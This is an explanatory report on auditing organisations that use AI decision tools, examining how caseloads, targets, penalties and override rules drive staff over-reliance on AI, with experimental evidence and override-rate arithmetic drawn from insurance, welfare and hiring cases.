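# Auditing How Organisations Use AI: Staffing, Targets and Override Rules as Evidence of Over-Reliance

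## What does it mean to audit the organisation that uses an AI system?

Insurers, banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to help decide whether to pay a claim, grant a loan, interview an applicant or stop a benefit. Often an employee sees the system's output and then makes or confirms the decision. An audit can test the system. It can also examine the organisation, including how many cases each employee must decide, how employees are paid and instructed, and what happens to employees who disagree with the system.

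Suppose two health insurers buy the same model, which recommends whether to pay or refuse each claim. One insurer gives reviewers 15 minutes per claim and rewards them for catching errors. The other gives them one minute and penalises them for disagreeing with the model. An auditor who compares the model's recommendations on past claims with the correct decisions will get the same result at both companies. If the model recommends refusing a valid claim, the claim seems far more likely to be paid at the first insurer, but the auditor can't find out whether this is true by testing the model.

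Both insurers are deployers, organisations that use an AI system in their own work, as distinct from the developer that built it. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act makes the same distinction but calls the developer a "provider". A model audit tests an AI system's outputs, for example for accuracy or bias. A deployer audit examines how an organisation staffs, pays, instructs and checks the people who use the system. Earlier work on AI has also proposed auditing organisations, but sometimes the developer rather than the deployer. *Auditing large language models* (2023) proposes "governance audits" of technology providers' procedures and accountability structures, alongside performance tests of models and applications. Such a governance audit would cover the company that built the claims model but neither of the insurers using it.

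Some invented figures make the remaining terms concrete. Say each insurer handles 1,000 claims and the model gets 50 of them wrong.

| Per 1,000 claims | 15 minutes a file, rewards for caught errors | One minute a file, penalties for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff accept | 10 | 45 |
| Right recommendations that staff reverse | 10 | 0 |
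| Over-reliance rate | 20% | 90% |
| Override rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Wrong final decisions | 20 | 45 |

Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs, and the over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that staff accept. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling. A reviewer can distrust the model and still accept its mistakes, because people also defer to save time or lighten their workload. Under-reliance means rejecting correct outputs. The 15-minute insurer has a little under-reliance, with staff rejecting 10 of 950 correct recommendations, and a bonus for caught errors might well encourage more.

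An override is a human decision that departs from the AI's output. The override rate counts both good and bad overrides. The 15-minute insurer's 5%, for example, consists of 40 corrections and 10 new mistakes. Caseload is the number of cases one reviewer must decide in a given period. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, a reviewer can decide 32 cases at 15 minutes each, or 480 at one minute each.

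Some over-reliance hurts no one, and no reviewer could have prevented some of the rest. Of the 45 errors that slip through at the one-minute insurer, suppose 15 are claims that the company paid but should have refused. The company loses money, but the patient loses nothing. Suppose another six depend on a medical record that nobody sent in, so even the most careful reader of the file would have missed them. That leaves 24 cases of harmful reliance, meaning over-reliance that injures people and that a feasible review would have prevented. This count depends on what review the insurer could reasonably have provided, which somebody has to decide. A competitor that spends 15 minutes on each file is useful evidence.

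One possible cause of all this is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, trace it to a mixture of technical, psychological and social factors, including tiredness, training, screen design and workload. But a reviewer at the one-minute insurer may have no such bias. She may suspect that a refusal is wrong, lack the time to confirm it, and know that disagreeing will count against her. Training her to be sceptical of computers would do little good. For an auditor, the psychological cause is often less important than how the work is arranged, which the employer can change.

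### Human review as the promised safeguard

The question matters in practice because lawmakers and companies often answer worries about AI by pointing to a human reviewer. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems (a legal category that includes certain uses in education, asylum and criminal justice) so that people can oversee them effectively and can disregard, override or reverse an output. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) complain in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that proposals for human oversight in general are usually vague about what the overseer should do day to day. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a reviewer is formally part of the process but lacks the practical capacity to exercise independent judgement.

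The fullest official treatment of the problem is *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The paper lists twelve mistaken assumptions. Two concern the technology, such as the belief that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven concern how people and machines interact, and three concern how the operators behave. The paper covers simple rule-based programs as well as AI, and it offers no legal interpretation.

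Several of the assumptions are about attention and knowledge. The EDPS rejects the idea that automation does not affect human judgement, citing a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. The EDPS also doubts that explanations reliably help. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations that came with simple, readable explanations made the choices worse.

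The assumptions about authority and intention matter most in an audit of the employer. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used a profiling program to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use that authority, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a program compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under internal policies and targets that prioritised the number of notices over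 their accuracy.

These cases show that the failure happens, but not how often, because the EDPS picked them to illustrate its points. They also don't show how much working conditions contributed. Robodebt, for example, might have produced many wrong debts even with unhurried staff, because the fault began in how the scheme inferred a debt from the data.

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues: operators need a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, real freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. A software vendor can supply much of what the first two require by building an override button and showing the evidence on screen, but only the employer decides whether a reviewer who overrides the system loses a bonus. The EDPS paper therefore recommends regular external audits that cover the human factors as well as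 the system's technical performance.

The EDPS gives auditors less help in deciding how effective oversight must be. It counts oversight as "effective" if there is a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By that standard, even the insurer with one-minute reviews could claim that its oversight is somewhat effective, because its reviewers cut the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 45. Reviewers at the insurer with 15-minute reviews cut it to 20. An auditor would need some idea of what a reasonable review achieves before calling the weaker result a failure.

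The way the AI Act divides duties is another reason to audit the deployer. The Act mentions automation bias only in the duties of providers, who must enable overseers to remain aware of it. But Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the bias arises at the deployer, which controls workload and the working environment. They think it plausible to read a similar duty into the deployer's own obligations, though the Act doesn't state one.

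### What an auditor could ask to see

A second EDPS document, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), suggests what records a conscientious deployer would keep. It is for EU institutions to check whether they state the power to override in the job description, set a maximum workload for each shift, record and analyse every override, and sample their decision logs. It is a self-assessment tool and expressly not a formal test of compliance. An outside auditor can draw on six kinds of evidence, which differ considerably in what they can show.

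Written policies could show the organisation's override rule, which sets out who may depart from the AI's output, when, and with what justification. But what a policy permits may differ from what happens in practice. For example, an auditor in Poland who had read only the formal rule would have found that advisers had full authority to correct the program.

Pay plans and performance targets could show what the employer rewards. A target is any measure, such as speed or agreement with the AI, that the employer uses to judge or pay staff. At the one-minute insurer, the document setting the penalty for disagreement would probably be the most revealing. Robodebt's volume targets are the same sort of evidence. Targets show that staff were under pressure, but not how far they gave way to it.

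An auditor can use staffing tables to estimate how long reviewers spend on each file. If ten reviewers work eight hours each and close 4,000 files in a day, they spend an average of 72 seconds per file, whatever the organisation promises in its policy manual. Reviewers may sensibly spend less time on trivial files and more on hard ones, so the auditor would also want to know how the files were sorted.

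System logs could show when a reviewer opened a case, when she closed it and whether she changed the outcome. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check the time stamps of decisions for signs of lapsed attention, but warn that a single decision will rarely prove bias. Auditors can also use logs to calculate how often reviewers agree with the system. An external audit of VioGén, Spain's system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS is right to read that figure cautiously, because officers who checked every case with care would also agree 95% of the time with a system that was right 95% of the time.

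Interviews could reveal things nobody wrote down, such as a manager who frowns on overrides, a colleague who lost a bonus, or a reviewer who does not know how to reopen a file. Staff may answer less candidly if they fear for their jobs, and managers have their own reasons to describe the culture as healthy. Interviews work best when auditors check them and the documents against each other.

Case files are the only one of the six that bears directly on whether the accepted output was wrong. In a file re-review, experts re-decide a sample of closed cases without seeing the AI's output, and the auditor compares their decisions with the originals. This is expensive, and it works only where experts can agree on a right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example in which a system invites four of ten male applicants and three of ten female ones. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which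 is below the system provider's 80% fairness threshold, but the employer may still judge the selection fair. If the auditor and the employer disagree about what counts as an error, they cannot agree on an over-reliance rate.

### The chain that has to hold

A deployer audit can detect harmful reliance on AI and lead to action only if all four of these things are true. Working conditions must affect how far people rely on the AI, and that reliance must leave traces. An auditor must be able to obtain the traces and read them correctly, and someone must have the power to act on the result.

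The effect of working conditions should be tested through experiments on workload and incentives rather than assumed. If reviewers accepted 90% of the model's errors whether they had one minute or 15, perhaps because the errors were too subtle to spot in either case, auditors could not use a staffing table to judge the danger to patients. Pressure to find fault can also push people to reject sound advice, and Laux and Ruschemeier note that this overcorrection also harms people.

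Even when traces exist, they can mislead. Kasneci and Kasneci observe that when staff approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be strong or the staff may not be properly checking its outputs. The one-minute insurer's override rate of 0.5% is what flawless reviewers would produce if the model were right 99.5% of the time. If a model audit shows that the model is right only 95% of the time, the auditor can rule out that explanation, so interpreting the override rate requires both kinds of audit.

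Access depends on which records deployers keep and who may demand them. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and to cooperate with the authorities. Those duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to the annotated *Article 26*. The logs may not include bonus schemes or shift rotas, and whether anyone can compel an employer to produce those is a separate legal question.

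The power to act is the least technical requirement, and organisations can withhold it while appearing open to scrutiny. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm but was asked to sign non-disclosure agreements. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS recounts that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

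## Do heavy caseloads and targets make people defer to AI?

In the invented example, reviewers with one minute per claim accepted 90% of the model's errors, and reviewers with 15 minutes accepted 20%. Experiments that put real people under pressure have found smaller differences, and sometimes none. Most used an on-screen countdown, which is a rough stand-in for a daily quota of claims. None of the experiments below copied the one-minute insurer's penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

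### Workload

The idea that busy people stop checking machines draws heavily on research on aircraft cockpits. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple desktop computer simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures. When watching for malfunctions was their only job, people caught the failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was.

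In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments that followed and similarly concluded that people become complacent when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention.

A claims reviewer with 480 files a day is rushed but may have only one task. The cockpit finding applies better to someone like a nurse who answers AI alerts while looking after patients. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites later research that found automation bias even in people with only one task, possibly because the machine's output was hard to verify. To assess workload, an auditor therefore needs to know what else reviewers are doing and how much effort it takes to check one output, as well as how many files they handle.

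People may also defer to AI because correcting it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. An insurer could create the same obstacle by accident if it lets reviewers confirm a refusal with one click but requires them to fill in a form to pay the claim. Reviewers with heavy caseloads would have less time for the form.

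### Time pressure

Some of the clearest evidence that hurry causes over-reliance comes from a game in which people treat sick aliens. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked online workers to prescribe medicines by applying logical rules shown on the screen. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In an experiment with 316 people, some had a timer that allowed 60 seconds per alien, though nothing happened if they overran, and others had no timer.

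Among people who saw the AI's recommendation before answering, the timer raised the over-reliance rate from 41% to 59%. It also cut the average time per puzzle from 76 seconds to 41. Among people who had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, the rate rose less, from 36% to 44%. An auditor would therefore want to know whether reviewers see the recommendation before forming their own view.

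The 59% needs some care because Swaroop and colleagues counted accepting either the inferior medicine or the wrong one as over-reliance. In their earlier, smaller experiment, 159 people each worked both with and without the timer, and the rate was only slightly higher with it (56% compared with 51%), a difference that could easily be chance. They noticed that people who had worked with the timer kept hurrying after it was removed, which would have narrowed the gap. If office workers behave the same way, an insurer that relaxes its quotas just before an audit may not get careful reviews straight away.

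In the larger experiment, the timer hardly changed overall accuracy among people who saw the AI's recommendation first. They scored 0.77 out of 1 without the timer and 0.74 with it, while people with no AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51. This is probably because the AI was usually right, so agreeing quickly usually did no harm. A manager who tracked only average quality could conclude that a higher quota had done no damage, even though staff were catching fewer of the AI's mistakes.

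Time pressure can also reduce reliance on AI. In Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), people gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then could reconsider. According to Swaroop and colleagues, cutting the time before the first answer did not consistently increase reliance, and cutting the time to reconsider usually reduced it. Perhaps people in a hurry stick with whatever answer is already in front of them. If so, hurried reviewers at an insurer whose software fills in "refuse" before they open the file would tend to keep the AI's answer.

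Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that time pressure can make people worse at telling right AI advice from wrong, rather than more deferential. They had 302 online workers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong half the time. Some participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. When the advice came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, this time limit made people significantly worse both at resisting wrong advice and at accepting right advice. The task was unusual, though, because people can spot fake reviews only about 55% of the time unaided, so participants had little chance of checking the AI properly.

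Two reports from 2026 include null results. In one, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 485 people reasoning puzzles that have tempting wrong answers, along with a chatbot they could consult. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to be wrong on some of the puzzles. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers 74.6% of the time with no time limit and 72.3% of the time with a 30-second limit. The limit did not make people more likely to follow bad advice, although it did make the puzzles harder. Without the chatbot, accuracy fell from 46.9% to 32.6%, counting anyone who ran out of time as wrong. Because people often followed wrong answers even without a time limit, an auditor who looked only for rushed staff would have missed this over-reliance.

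Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the same people repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of a clinically important 25% threshold. Wrong AI advice turned a correct judgement into an incorrect one in 19 of 280 assessments without the countdown and 19 of 280 with it.

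The countdown did raise average reliance on the AI, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its estimate. When people went wrong, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, though 19 cases in each condition are too few to support a firm conclusion. Some of the 38 reversals may have had little to do with the AI, since people sometimes judge the same image differently the second time. Rosbach and colleagues also acknowledge that time pressure in a real laboratory tends to come from the number of cases rather than a countdown.

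Differences in how tight the time limits were may explain some of the variation in these results, but not all of it. The timer nearly halved the time people spent on each alien, whereas pathologists normally estimate tumour cells at a glance, so a ten-second limit may have affected them little. But Shaw and Nave's limit was tight enough to hurt unaided performance, and it still did not increase deference to bad advice. The type of task and the order in which people see the advice probably matter too, and nobody has a formula for calculating an over-reliance rate from minutes per file.

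### Accountability

Making people answer for their work can improve checking, depending on what they have to answer for. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this in simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. People held to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer problems that the aid had failed to flag and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Those held to account for other parts of the job did not improve in the same way. Robodebt's managers set volume targets, which held staff to account for output rather than accuracy.

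Accountability has a less dependable effect on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline-type scenarios to pilots trained on highly automated cockpits and found that telling them they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, double-checked the automation more. But the researchers found this pattern only after the fact, and the causation could run either way, since careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. An insurer's policy that "the reviewer is responsible for every decision" is therefore weak evidence that anyone is checking.

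Bonuses and feedback together can help people reject a chatbot's wrong answers. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group still accepted more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers, but it rejected 42.3% of them, compared with 20.0% in the group without bonuses or feedback. It also followed more of the right answers, 92.2% against 87.6%, so it did not become more sceptical of good advice. Because Shaw and Nave introduced the pay and the feedback together, their experiment can't separate the effects of the two. A claims reviewer who never hears about successful appeals doesn't get this kind of feedback.

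Penalties for mistakes may make people more likely to accept wrong advice from AI. Haduong and Smith tested a condition in which participants earned the usual 50-cent bonus for each right answer but lost 80 cents for each wrong one. The measure of how well people resisted wrong advice fell by 6% in the group that saw no explanation and by 8% in the group that saw ChatGPT's explanations. Haduong and Smith had expected the penalty to make people use the AI more sensibly. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found only a trend in the same direction. Participants with more to lose tended to accept more wrong advice, even though they took longer over their decisions.

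These results may depend on whether people could find the mistake. A determined person can solve a reasoning puzzle, and Shaw and Nave's participants also learned from each error. But people can do little more than guess whether a hotel review is fake, and with money at stake they may prefer the machine's guess to their own. If so, an insurer that fines reviewers for errors would get better checking from those who have the full medical record and more deference from those who don't. This is speculative, but an auditor could test it by comparing teams with and without the full record.

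### Blame

A reviewer may also follow an AI because doing so protects her from blame. If she pays a claim against the model's advice and the claim turns out to be fraudulent, the mistake is hers, but if she refuses a valid claim on the model's advice, she can say that she followed the system. She might do this even when she has plenty of time and is sure the model is wrong.

The best-known field evidence comes from bail hearings in Kentucky. Judges there see a risk score for each defendant, and a 2011 law added a recommendation, for some scores, to release the defendant without requiring money. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), the economist Alex Albright compared cases with this lenient recommendation to similar cases without it. For borderline defendants, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 40%. Albright thinks the recommendation protected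 judges from blame, because they could point to the official advice if a released defendant went on to commit a violent crime.

Court records show what judges decided but not why. Judges may have read the recommendation as an instruction from the legislature, or found it the easiest option at the end of a long list of hearings. The results also don't amount to over-reliance in the sense used here, because many of those lenient decisions may have been correct. But they do show that a recommendation can change decisions beyond the effect of the information in the score. This matters for deployers that choose to show staff "approve" or "refuse" when they could show only a score.

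Haduong and Smith mention a survey of business managers by Gazit and colleagues (2023), in which the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and made reliance on AI less appropriate. The managers reported what they would do, so this is weaker evidence than Albright's. An auditor can check whether the organisation investigates mistaken acceptances of the AI's advice as readily as mistaken overrides. If it investigates only the overrides, reviewers have a reason to agree with the AI whatever their caseload.

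### Laboratory and workplace

Most of the experiments used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, and this appears to exaggerate the problem. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks that suited them. Some studies did find the bias in experts on realistic tasks, but their evidence for it was much weaker.

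The survey's explanation is that the online workers had no incentive to check the AI properly, since they try to finish as many tasks as fast as they can. That is a good reason not to apply their results to a hospital consultant, but the one-minute insurer's reviewers also have to finish as many tasks as they can, so the results shouldn't be dismissed for them. The more a deployer pushes its staff for speed, the more their working conditions resemble those on Mechanical Turk.

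Experienced staff can resist a faulty system. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a technical fault made the system show miscalculated scores for some cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. This held even when overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval, a requirement that an auditor would count as a warning sign.

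The hotline workers followed some of the wrong scores even though they had useful information of their own, including what the caller had told them and the family's records. De-Arteaga and colleagues did not compare busy workers with less busy ones, so their study can't show whether the same people would have noticed the errors if they had had one minute per call. Albright's study doesn't settle this either. Most of the experiments that varied the time available took place online, and the strongest evidence from real workplaces comes from studies that didn't vary it. Gaube and colleagues are right to say that the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood".

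### How suspicious should an auditor be?

If the effect from the larger alien experiment carried over to an insurer whose model makes 50 errors per 1,000 claims, staff without time pressure would accept about 20 of them and staff under pressure about 30. The roughly 10 extra errors would matter to the patients affected, but the gap in the invented example was 35. A caseload that is merely heavy is a reason to check some case files, but it is too weak to support a finding that staff are over-relying on the AI, especially since some time-pressure experiments found no increase in over-reliance.

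An auditor can show that a caseload is impossible without relying on psychological evidence. If reviewers averaged 72 seconds per file and a typical medical record takes five minutes to read, they did not read most of those records in full. The auditor would have to assess separately how much harm resulted.

What a target rewards matters more than how much pressure it creates. A volume target that ignores accuracy deserves about as much suspicion as a heavy caseload. A target for agreement with the AI deserves more, because it penalises reviewers for correcting the AI's errors. None of the experiments above tested such a target, so the case against it rests on reasoning about incentives and on what happened at organisations that tried it. Bonuses for accuracy are mildly reassuring if staff also learn about their mistakes.

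A comfortable caseload does not rule out over-reliance. Shaw and Nave's participants followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers even without time pressure. People also differ in how much they defer to AI. Swaroop and colleagues found that those who over-relied in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second, with or without a timer. If one reviewer accepts everything and a colleague with the same quota regularly catches errors, the quota is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

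## What can caseloads, review times and override rates prove?

Simple arithmetic can show that a caseload is too large for staff to review properly, and similar arithmetic on override rates can show that staff accepted most of the AI's errors. But the first calculation requires knowing how long a proper review takes, and the second requires knowing how often the AI is wrong. The deployer's own records usually don't include either number.

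### The time check

Let *n* be the number of reviewers, *h* the hours each of them works in a month, *c* the number of cases they decide in that month, and *m* the minutes a proper review takes. The average time available for a case, *t*, is

*t* = 60*nh* / *c* minutes.

If reviewers have an average of *t* minutes per case and a proper review takes *m* minutes, where *t* is less than *m*, they can properly review at most a share *t*/*m* of the cases. For example, five reviewers who each work 120 hours have 36,000 minutes in total, or three minutes for each of 12,000 cases. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, they can properly review at most 20% of the cases.

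This ceiling is generous to the deployer because it allows no time for the other 80% of cases. If reviewers spend one minute on each of those, the ceiling drops to about 14%. Meetings and training also lower it. If they cut casework from 120 hours a month to 100, the average falls to 2.5 minutes per case and the ceiling drops from 20% to 17%.

The deployer's best reply is that most cases don't need 15 minutes. If 90% need one minute and 10% need 15, the average is 2.4 minutes and five reviewers are enough. An auditor can test this by timing experts as they work through a random sample of files. If the AI sorts the files, a difficult case that it wrongly marks as simple will get only one minute.

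The time check shows that at least 9,600 cases went without a proper review, which is serious if the company promised one for every customer. It does not give the over-reliance rate, because the number of errors that got through depends on how staff chose which cases to examine. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers have time to examine 20% properly. If they choose those cases at random, about 80% of the errors will get no proper review. If they are very good at spotting suspicious cases, every error could be among the 20% they examine, and they could catch them all.

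System logs can show how the time was spread, but logged times can make a review look more or less careful than it was. A file left open over lunch looks like a careful review. A reviewer who reads the medical record in another program and then opens the case only to click "confirm" looks careless, so very short averages, such as those reported at the US health insurer Cigna, need checking. If all the logged minutes add up to more than the hours that staff worked, the log includes time when screens were idle.

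### The override rate

Four quantities describe what happens to the AI's outputs:

- *e* is the AI's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong.
- *o* is the override rate, the share of all outputs that staff change.
- *R* is the over-reliance rate, the share of wrong outputs that staff accept.
- *F* is the share of right outputs that staff override.

Every override changes either a wrong output or a right one, so

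*o* = *e*(1 − *R*) + (1 − *e*)*F*.

The logs show only the override rate, *o*. If an AI recommends yes or no in 10,000 cases, with an error rate of 10% and an override rate of 5%, staff have overridden 500 outputs. Two very different offices could produce that number.

| Per 10,000 cases | Every override hits an error | Overrides fall at random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs corrected | 500 | 50 |
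| Wrong outputs accepted | 500 | 950 |
| Right outputs reversed | 0 | 450 |
| Over-reliance rate (*R*) | 50% | 95% |
| Wrong final decisions | 500 | 1,400 |

The second office has the same override rate as the first, but it would make fewer mistakes without reviewers, since the AI alone makes only 1,000.

The equation is still useful when overrides are rare. *F* cannot be negative, so *e*(1 − *R*) cannot be larger than *o*. Dividing by *e* and rearranging gives a minimum for the over-reliance rate whenever *o* is below *e*:

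*R* ≥ 1 − *o*/*e*.

Staff cannot have corrected more errors than the number of decisions they overrode. If the AI is wrong in 10% of 10,000 cases and staff override 2% of the cases, they correct at most 200 of the 1,000 errors. They accept at least 800 errors, or 80%, however skilled they are.

At the invented insurer with one-minute reviews, the model was wrong 5% of the time and staff overrode 0.5% of its outputs, so they must have accepted at least 90% of the wrong outputs. The true figure was also 90%. At the insurer with 15-minute reviews, both rates were 5%, so the minimum is zero and the auditor learns nothing. An auditor can therefore use an override rate to show that over-reliance is high, but not that it is low, because staff may have overridden only correct outputs.

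An auditor can make the same calculation separately for the outputs most likely to hurt someone. Suppose an insurer's AI recommends 1,000 refusals, 200 of them wrong, and staff reverse 30. They have then accepted at least 85% of the wrong refusals. If the same staff often correct overpayments, the company's overall override rate could still look acceptable.

The calculation also assumes that each output is either right or wrong and that staff either accept it or don't. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that text from a language model can be partly correct. A reviewer who fixes a date in an AI-written case summary has changed the output, but may still have accepted a mistaken conclusion. An auditor should therefore count only changes to the decision.

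### Where the error rate can come from

The AI's error rate has to come from outside the logs, because they record what the AI recommended and what the reviewer did but not who was right. Treating every override as an AI error doesn't help, because it makes the error rate *e* equal to the override rate *o*, and the minimum over-reliance rate is then zero whatever the staff did.

A vendor's published accuracy is a poor guide to a tool's error rate if it is based on other customers' cases. Re-reviewing a sample of the deployer's own files is better. A seeded test avoids the need to estimate the error rate, because the auditor knows which outputs are wrong. An estimate from a sample is uncertain, so a fair auditor would use the low end of the range. If experts find 40 errors in 400 randomly chosen cases, the true error rate is probably between 7% and 13%. With an override rate of 2%, the auditor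 can safely say that staff accepted at least 71% of the errors, rather than the 80% implied by the sample's 10% error rate.

Appeals may take less work to use as evidence, since somebody has already decided each case again, but they cover only the decisions that people contested. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 claims, 50 patients appeal and the insurer reverses 40 of the refusals. The reversal rate is 80%. If the appeals were decided correctly, 40 refusals were wrong and ten were right, but the other 950 are unknown, so the true error rate across all the refusals could be anything from 4% to 99%.

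Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which pushes the reversal rate above the true error rate. But some of these patients never appeal, because they don't know how or, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes, because they fear it will count against them.

Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide public health coverage mainly to older Americans, shows how far the reversal rate on appeal can exceed the error rate. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, examined a random sample of 250 refusals to approve care in advance, made by 15 of the largest insurers during one week of June 2019. Its report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), estimated that 13% of such refusals were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. An earlier report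 by the same office found that insurers reversed about 75% of the refusals that people appealed between 2014 and 2016. The comparison is rough because the years differ and the 75% includes refusals to pay for care already given. Still, an auditor who took the reversal rate as the error rate would probably have overestimated it several times over.

Dividing reversals by all refusals, rather than by appeals alone, gives something closer to a minimum error rate. In 2018 Medicare Advantage insurers refused 1.5 million advance requests and reversed 86,193 of those refusals on appeal, just under 6%. The watchdog's later study, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), covered requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. People appealed 18% of the refusals and won 95% of those appeals, so insurers reversed about 17%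 of all refusals. The watchdog was rightly worried about the 82% that nobody appealed.

The true share of errors could be lower than even 17%. KFF, a health policy research organisation, warns in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that a reversal may mean the first request lacked a required document, in which case the insurer may have been right to refuse on the file it had.

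Reversal rates also depend on the type of care and the rules for appeals. The American Hospital Association reported in June 2026 that insurers had reversed 36% of appealed refusals for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, far below the 95% for nursing facilities. In *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), KFF found that the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2025, but only 43% in the federally run marketplace for individual insurance. This may be because insurers look harder at the first appeal in Medicare Advantage, where any refusal they uphold automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals, so a company that reports reversing 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

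Better appeals data still wouldn't measure the AI's error rate, because people appeal final decisions. The data would leave out AI errors that staff caught and claims that the insurer paid by mistake, which patients don't complain about.

### When more overriding makes decisions worse

A high override rate is not a reliable sign of good oversight, even if a low one is suspicious. Two studies of real decisions show why.

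In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that had introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked. The test seems to have been useful, because workers hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer. This mattered to the companies because they gave new workers weeks of paid training, and half of those who left did so within 99 days.

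Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better test rating went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Those who made more exceptions made worse hires. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time, even after the researchers accounted for location and the mix of applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those with more exceptions should have made better hires.

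The companies' records don't show job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where the green applicants had turned the job down. To check whether managers were choosing well, the researchers looked at people who were passed over one month and hired later. Green applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed roughly 14% longer than the red hires. When a green had been passed over for a yellow, the difference was only 4% and could have been chance. Perhaps managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work, but where the companies measured output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that exceptions improved it. Managers may well have more useful knowledge in skilled jobs, or when they will supervise the person they hire.

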